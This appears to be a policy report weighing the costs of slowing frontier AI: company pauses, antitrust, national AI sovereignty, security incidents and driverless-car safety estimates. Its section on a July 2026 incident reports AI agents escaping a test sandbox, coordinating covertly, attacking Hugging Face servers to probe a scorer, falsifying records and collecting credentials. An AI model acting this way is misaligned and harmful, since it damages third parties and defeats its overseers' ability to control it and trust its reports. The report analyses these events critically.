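Anthropic had partly disclosed the six-week delay before announcing it 11 days after the listing. Its prospectus of 26 October said the company had postponed training a new model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or can confirm when training begins. Tech Trenches still believes there was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

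Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index company MSCI was adding it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay, though they evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the November essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions. He said the only federal bill it had promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. The draft contradicts two of the essay's main demands. Bullock suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and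 see whether Anthropic supports it.

Anthropic has also lost the trust of some former allies. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with it, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

In its defence, Anthropic can point to Mythos, which it held back from February to June. Amodei says the delay probably lost it much of a several-month lead. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices because job candidates and customers ask for them. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is an example. Google is a counterexample, having released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

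Anthropic's record is a good reason to doubt that it will restrain itself when doing so becomes expensive. It is a much weaker objection to the proposed law, because the law would take some decisions about restraint away from Anthropic.

### Who should hold the brake

For now, each company controls its own delays. Anthropic decides when its delay has achieved enough, and which research is exempt from the 14-day wait because it counts as safety work. Amodei accepts that this cannot last, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

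Embedded evaluators could find out what a company is doing, but they couldn't stop it unless a law gave them that power. They also differ from bank supervisors, who work for the state. The American Conservative says Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture would have a strong reason not to upset its client. Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

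A regulator would have the power that evaluators lack, and could abuse it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The worry is reasonable, since the US government kept its rules for frontier developers private in 2026. Published thresholds and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce the danger of favouritism, but would not help officials who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

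### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but if competitors simply agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. They could treat a pact to develop AI more slowly the same way. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, which the society said endangered public safety. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

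Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver. Like Altman, OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver in safety work, and said the companies were already talking, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because sharing test results carries less legal risk than agreeing on a pace of development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse.

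Even public support for slowing AI development has led to a lawsuit. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. These letters would not require a change in the law, but they would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

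A law that made every frontier company wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves. But Congress may take years to pass one. Amodei argued in September that companies should set standards together in the meantime, but that approach carries the greatest antitrust risk.

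## The case for depending on neither the United States nor China

Governments outside the United States and China mostly choose whose AI systems their hospitals, ministries and companies will use, and many would rather rely on neither country. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has counted 139 government-backed projects to build national AI capability in 56 jurisdictions outside those two countries, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift post by one of the people who did the count.

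### Why neither supplier looks safe

Advocates of technological sovereignty point out that both powers have used their place in supply chains against others. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and its June 2026 order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty* also cites American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court as a sign of how exposed Europe is. China answered the chip controls by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. These bans are evidence that Beijing will use leverage when it has it, though they involved minerals rather than AI models.

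On 3 June, nine days before the American order, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies behind its hospitals and energy grids (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). At the launch of Canada's AI strategy the same month, Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that AI "could be weaponised against us", as payment systems and supply chains had been (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, transcript). The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes AI as a game dominated by "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and says foreign models could be used as leverage, above all in government and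 defence.

India is by far the poorest of the three and has the least to spend per person on alternatives. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy institute NITI Aayog, said the June order reinforced the need for self-reliance, but admitted that India still lacks its own chips and platforms (Outlook Business, *US AI export controls wake-up call for India to be self-reliant*).

On this view, waiting makes the problem worse because institutions build around whatever they use first. Staff learn one system, programmers write software for it, and replacing it costs more each year. This has already happened with cloud computing in Europe, where American companies hold about 70% of the EU market, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026).

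### Training a national model

A country that trains its own model decides what goes into it and who may use it. It can also serve languages that foreign developers neglect. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, began with that problem. Outlook Business' *Tokens, Talent and Sarvam AI's Big Fight to Build a Frontier LLM* reports that only about 1% of the text used to train the big Western models was in Indian languages, and that those models worked poorly for people who switch between English, Hindi and Bangla in one sentence.

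India supports Sarvam and other developers through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, or roughly $1.1 billion. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* lists 45.6 billion rupees for compute and 19.7 billion for models. The whole budget is well under half the cost of a single frontier-sized cluster of chips.

Sarvam used the mission's machines to train a model with 105 billion parameters from scratch. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published in April by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gave it 18 points on an index that combines many tests, when the best American models scored above 50. Sarvam's previous model, adapted from one by the French company Mistral, scored 8, so Sarvam was improving quickly from a low base. Sarvam is now working towards a model with a trillion parameters.

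Even a successful national model leaves the country dependent on foreign chips and the software that runs them. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) points out that Sarvam trained its leading models with Nvidia's software on thousands of imported Nvidia chips. ZenteiQ, another developer in the mission, used Google's cloud chips. An American ban on chip sales would mainly hurt India's efforts to train later models.

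After the June order, some Indians wanted to spend far more. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, nearly five times the mission's entire budget. The fund would pay for a frontier-sized cluster but would not by itself supply the researchers or the chips.

### Running open-weight models at home

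Downloading a model that someone else has trained is much cheaper than training one. The main costs are the machines and the people to run them, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate at no more than the low hundreds of millions of dollars. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, says the government already uses open-weight models internally because the data then stays in the country (NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*).

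Users also give up some capability. From January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one measure. A model four months behind is good enough for most office work. But a combined measure can hide a wider gap in a particular skill, and the British and American hacking tests in July showed a large gap.

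Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this remedy can look like swapping dependence on the United States for dependence on China. In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service that runs the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi alongside Google's Gemma. Critics objected that a company with public money for an Indian model was selling access to Chinese ones. *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026) reports that Krishnan defended the service on the grounds that Sarvam was providing it from India. Hosting the models in India protects the country against a cut-off, but leaves it relying on Chinese developers for new versions and on foreign suppliers for chips.

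### Keeping several suppliers

A government can also use foreign systems but stay able to leave any one of them. It signs contracts with at least two providers and keeps its data and instructions in a form that each can use. It periodically moves real work to the backup and measures how long the switch takes and what breaks. Without such tests, officials may learn only during a cut-off that the backup model misreads their forms or that its provider has no spare capacity.

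The government pays for a second contract and for the tests, which costs little compared with training a model, and its staff have to avoid features that only one supplier offers. The protection depends on the suppliers answering to different governments. Krishnan says the IndiaAI Mission never relied on Nvidia alone, because it also offers AMD's and Google's chips. That helps if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but all three companies are American, so one export order could cover them all.

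A country that loses access to a foreign model may have no equal substitute. When the United States restored Indian customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, it kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, the model with the strongest hacking capabilities. Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) says the Indian government responded by focusing less on securing access to any single foreign model and more on being able to evaluate, run and protect AI systems itself.

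### Pooling compute with allies

Several countries together can afford machines that none of them would buy alone. EU countries do this through a joint body, EuroHPC, which is paying half of the €387.8 million for Lumi-AI, a supercomputer in Finland. A consortium is paying the rest. The French state owns the company leading the work, but the AI chips come from AMD, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*.

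The EU's next project is much larger. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very big models. It hopes to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion of private investment. It has since extended one deadline to 30 December and expects to choose the winners in early 2027, with construction to begin that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

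European governments have been slow to commit money to the AI gigafactories. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, a Romanian report based on Politico's, says 18 of the 27 member states have promised about €3 billion in total and the other nine have promised nothing. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget. National commitments must at least match the EU's contribution, so the €3 billion promised would support no more than about €6 billion of public money.

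Pooling does almost nothing to reduce dependence on foreign chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get hardware. Each member also comes to depend on its partners, who may want the same machines during a crisis. Under the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which they launched in February 2026, Canada and Germany plan to go beyond sharing hardware by using common models and agreeing on how to test them.

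### What the EU has proposed and what it has adopted

The Commission's package of 3 June contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, as well as an open-source strategy and a plan for AI in energy. By early December the EU had adopted neither law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the second as legislation in progress on 18 November. A week earlier, the two members of the European Parliament responsible for it had presented a draft report, which is not Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that most of the sums in the package are targets for money the Commission hopes to raise, including €200 billion for data centres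 by 2036.

The cloud law is meant to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Public bodies would also have to sort their cloud services into four levels of protection according to how sensitive the work is. The table is based on Mayer Brown's summary.

| Level | Main conditions for the cloud provider | Estimated share of public-sector uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has an establishment in the EU, keeps customers' data there and assesses itself | 70% |
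| 2 | Passes an outside audit; if under foreign control, shows that it can prevent foreign access and disruption | 20% |
| 3 | Is free of foreign control, with limited exceptions, and uses staff who are EU citizens | 9% |
| 4 | Is free of foreign control and has effective control of critical software | 1% |

The law would therefore generally exclude an American company's European subsidiary from only about a tenth of public work. Many non-EU companies and groups still call the proposal discriminatory. The draft report raises the opposite concern, that providers could seek out a lenient national assessor and win a "sovereign" label they don't deserve. It calls for common standards and accredited auditors to prevent this.

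### Self-reliance as a form of delay

If a country insists on using its own weaker AI systems, its people miss some of the benefits that better ones could bring. The loss could be most serious in computer security. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. A ministry that had checked its software only with a weaker model would be poorly prepared for attackers using a better one.

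Canada's plans show how preferring domestic AI could delay adoption. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% by 2034. Yet Carney said Canada would buy from abroad only after it had tried to build at home and then to partner with allies. If officials followed that order strictly, many offices would wait years for a Canadian product. The written strategy is looser and allows buying existing products "when appropriate".

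Supporters of sovereignty can reply that few of them propose giving up foreign models. A country can use the best American system today and keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines, so that it falls a few months behind only during a cut-off. Willingness to buy also does not guarantee a good defence, because a country may be unable to get the model it wants, as happened to India with Mythos 5.

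The reply is a good argument for keeping a national model as a fallback but a weak one for requiring public bodies to use it, since Sarvam's score in April was about a third of the best score. Money is a harder problem, because a government that spends on a national model has less left for training staff and repairing old software, which might protect the country more.

Sovereignty also doesn't protect a country from an accident with frontier AI. CIGI's *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* argues that decisions in Washington and Beijing will shape AI whatever Canada does, and recommends diplomacy, including with states that don't share Canada's values.

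### Two offers to the same countries

The United States and China are both courting governments that want to avoid depending on them. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies put together complete packages of chips, data, models, security and applications, and the US government promotes the ones it selects. The companies also get faster export licences and priority for federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by July. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, wants the world's next AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values". A buyer gets every layer from one source, which gives one foreign government influence over all of them.

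China presents the AI it offers other countries as open. In September, after American executives had called for a slowdown, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said all countries should promote the "open and inclusive" development of AI, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chinese companies partly support this claim by publishing strong models that anyone can download. The same article quotes JPMorgan's view that China is competing on cost, openness and distribution while the United States keeps the lead in capability. But countries that download a free model still need chips to run it, and China's chipmakers produce far less computing power than Nvidia.

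A country can combine the two offers by running Chinese models on American chips. India does this while training its own models, and it has joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains. The arrangement lasts only as long as Washington keeps selling India chips. Krishnan expects the sales to continue because he thinks the Americans regard India as a trusted partner.

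## What haste has cost so far

Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so stricter rules on release would not have prevented the accident. OpenAI had developed AI capabilities faster than its own controls. Harm to distressed people who confide in chatbots is a clearer example of the effects of releasing AI too early. Much of the danger from the weak encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 comes from organisations adopting a known defence too slowly.

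### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must turn a reported software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the open internet.

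About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact the report.

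The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They soon found their flags by a shortcut, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face had inferred from its own logs that the agents were after the solutions. METR's reading is probably better, because its researchers could see the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

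Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a few that refused, and one that stopped over ethical concerns but resumed when another agent told it to.

Some agents falsified their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all apparently aimed at the scorer rather than at people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true if the records the agents falsified are separate from those logs. METR could not rule out having missed larger falsifications.

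By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the public models and datasets that other developers download had been tampered with. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. The agents also took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines, without affecting customer data. Nobody has published a total cost. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in compute instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

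### Whether more time would have prevented it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the leaders handling the failure did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. The agents had a new message board by the next evening. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

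Waiting would have achieved little by itself, because nobody connected the warning signs in the six weeks between the first one and the attack. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Still, pausing for days or weeks in early July to find out what the agents had been doing might well have been enough to prevent the attack.

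It is less certain that OpenAI missed the signs because it was in a hurry. The company blames weaknesses in how staff escalated warnings, which a company can have even when it isn't rushing. It has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run.

Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, thinks the incident is less about models "going rogue" than about the infrastructure and controls around them, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. If he is right, developers mostly need stronger barriers, which they could build without slowing research for long. But OpenAI also found that the training of a predecessor to the main model had rewarded this kind of probing, which became more common during that training.

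Other developers have had similar trouble. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), so poor controls at one company cannot explain all of this. Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's creators, said that models had cheated on the test before but had always stayed inside the test environment (Doan and Anderson, *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*). Models seem to have learned to get out of tests faster than developers learned to contain them, which is a problem of capability development.

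The haste also delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### From one break-in to much of the internet

Amodei fears that more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He is extrapolating from the July incident, which supports him in some ways. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others stopped working on their tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

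There are good reasons to doubt the extrapolation. The agents ran without the safeguards of a commercial product. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Most of the roughly 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recorded also failed, according to Fortune (2026), and the agents sometimes blocked one another's work.

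The agents also depended on OpenAI's machines. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons METR could not establish. To take over much of the internet, agents would have to keep running after their developer noticed and hold out against defenders who also have AI. Stronger agents might manage that if they tried. METR did not investigate whether the July agents would have been willing to do more serious harm.

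An accident like this shows that some of the steps towards a catastrophe can happen. It provides much less evidence about the remaining steps, so it cannot establish the probability of a catastrophe. It may also lower the risk if developers fix what it exposed.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. Suppose the monthly risk of a catastrophe had been constant for the 48 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. At 6% a month, the chance of getting through all 48 months without one would have been 0.94⁴⁸, or about 5%. By the usual 5% statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only monthly risks above roughly 6%, and a risk that high would make a catastrophe within five years about 98% likely. The true risk could be far lower. It has probably changed over those months, because the models of 2022 could do very little by themselves.

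### Chatbots and people in distress

Far more people use ordinary chatbots than encounter AI agents that hack, and some of those users are suicidal. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which makes roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, and some may have found help through it.

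In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The testing allegation, if true, would be direct evidence of a hasty release, though the parents would still have to show that longer testing would have found the fault.

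OpenAI has admitted to haste in a related case. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, then began withdrawing it within days. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users had gone well. It had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI would probably have caught the problem if it had spent another week or two following up the testers' doubts.

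Longer testing would not catch every fault. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in very long conversations, and a company may discover such a fault only after many people have used the product for months. Supporters of speed describe this kind of learning through use, but here users are harmed while the developer learns, and fixing the product afterwards cannot undo a death.

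### Keeping Mythos from most users

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These organisations therefore had a head start of about two months.

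The danger was real, although outsiders disagreed about its size. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in discovering them was unclear. The ExploitGym results quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* also show a jump in exploitation. Mythos Preview completed 157 of the 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120, while an older OpenAI model completed 54 and every other model fewer than 15.

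GPT-5.5's score suggests that Anthropic could not have kept this ability scarce for long. Nobody can know how many attacks the restriction prevented, but it most likely gave defenders a few more months, which helped only to the extent that they used them. At the end of August, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months left to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many hospitals and water companies were evidently still not ready.

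Restrictions can also hamper defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ran it on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. It said this was not an argument against safeguards, but advised other defenders to have such a model ready.

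A developer can reduce this problem by restricting one ability instead of a whole model. OpenAI did this with Astra after judging that its hacking ability had reached a "critical" level. It planned a broad release but kept the strongest hacking features for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This approach helps most if defenders can become trusted testers quickly, ideally before an attack.

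### Weak encryption and a slow replacement

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments private on the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, but no one had publicly reported them. The companies informed the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

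They say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the National Security Agency, which had issued its own warning three days earlier, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both statements can be true if an attack is still difficult to carry out but could become easier.

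Withholding the methods can only delay attacks, because two companies made such discoveries separately within months. A third developer or a foreign intelligence service could do the same and might not disclose it. The lasting remedy is to replace the vulnerable encryption with post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist future quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, and the new weaknesses do not affect the versions approved by NIST, the American standards agency.

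Waiting to switch encryption does damage that nobody can undo. *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet*, a Czech report from Lupa.cz, cites an NSA warning that attackers are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it when they have the means. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2029 protects the records it sends from then on, but not those that someone copied in 2027.

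Slower capability development would have given organisations more time to switch before anyone found the weaknesses, but only if developers everywhere had slowed down. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that view, but it is more convincing here than it would be for misaligned agents, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone builds a stronger model. A government can also speed up the switch in its own country, whereas few can slow frontier AI development.

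The switch can go much faster than organisations had planned. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to finish theirs in several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Both are rich companies with large engineering staffs, so a small hospital or a local utility will probably need help to do the same.

Adopting a defence too hastily is also risky. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview in July to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme that is not yet in general use. An organisation that had rushed to adopt HAWK would have had to replace it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new ones. Organisations in a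 hurry are therefore safer with the standards NIST has already approved than with newer schemes that few people have tried to break.

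## What delay costs where it can be measured

Since nobody can list the people a delay harms, anyone who wants to know how many there are has to calculate. The basic sum multiplies three numbers:

cost of delay = benefit per year × years of delay × share of the benefit that the delay really postpones

People often forget the last number. If a regulator holds up a medical device for a year, but its maker could not have built any that year, the hold does not delay anyone's access to the device.

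### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has published enough data to try the method. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have been in 3.77, which means its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the estimated reduction was 95%, or 55 crashes.

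The simplest delay to estimate is a one-year halt to the existing service. In its previous update, Waymo (2026) counted a little over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the cars now cover about 200 million a year. If people drove those miles instead, there would be roughly 620 more injury crashes, about 40 of them serious or fatal. This is the most reliable estimate available because it applies Waymo's reduction in crashes to the places where Waymo measured it.

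Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes is more likely to hold elsewhere than the number of crashes it avoids per mile. Its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, and Americans drive about 1.7 trillion miles a year on urban roads other than interstates. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 million crashes avoided a year, but only about 3.1 million vehicles were in injury crashes in the whole country in 2024, according to government estimates reproduced by the National Safety Council. Waymo's taxis work mostly in dense districts where people crash more often, and its figure for human drivers includes an allowance for unreported crashes.

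A national estimate also needs the share of miles that driverless cars could replace. If they could take over all driving on urban roads other than interstates, that share would be 51% of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2025, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). This is slightly too high, since some of those roads are also freeways. About 18,000 of the year's 36,640 road deaths happened on those non-interstate urban roads, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

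Police recorded about 1.68 million injury crashes nationwide in 2024. If 51% of them happened on these roads and driverless cars prevented 82% of those, there would be about 700,000 fewer injury crashes a year. If deaths fell by the same percentage, about 14,700 fewer people would die.

If a one-year delay moved the whole spread of driverless cars back by a year, the lives lost would eventually add up to one full year of the final benefit. They would not reach 14,700 in the first year, because replacing so many cars would take years. Most of these deaths would come in the years when the cars would have been spreading fastest. The total would be smaller if companies later caught up.

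| What a one-year delay does | Share of the full yearly benefit postponed | Extra injury crashes | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the whole spread of driverless cars back a year | 100% | 700,000 | 14,700 |
| Same, but companies make up half the lost time | 50% | 350,000 | 7,400 |
| Stops Waymo's present taxis for a year without affecting later growth | About 0.1% | 620 | Too few to estimate |

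The range is enormous, and almost all of it comes from the share that people tend to leave out.

RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known earlier estimate. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared two policies across 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of those futures. In one, people can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are only 10% safer than the average driver, and the cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. The difference is about 26,000 lives for each year of delay. This is higher than 14,700 mainly because RAND assumed that driverless cars would take over 80% of all miles, including those on freeways and country roads, and become 90% safer.

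RAND's argument relied on cars improving faster once many people used them. Waymo has since come close to RAND's "nearly perfect" level for injury crashes in cities with a fleet of about 4,000, and nobody had to sell millions of mediocre cars first. The choice between releasing early and waiting for safety was therefore less stark than the model implied. (Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND says this did not influence the work.)

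### How well the Waymo figures hold up

Waymo has a stake in these results, but outsiders have checked some of them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. In San Francisco it was 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

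Waymo's own results also vary by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. With the Los Angeles figure, the estimate of 14,700 deaths falls to 11,700.

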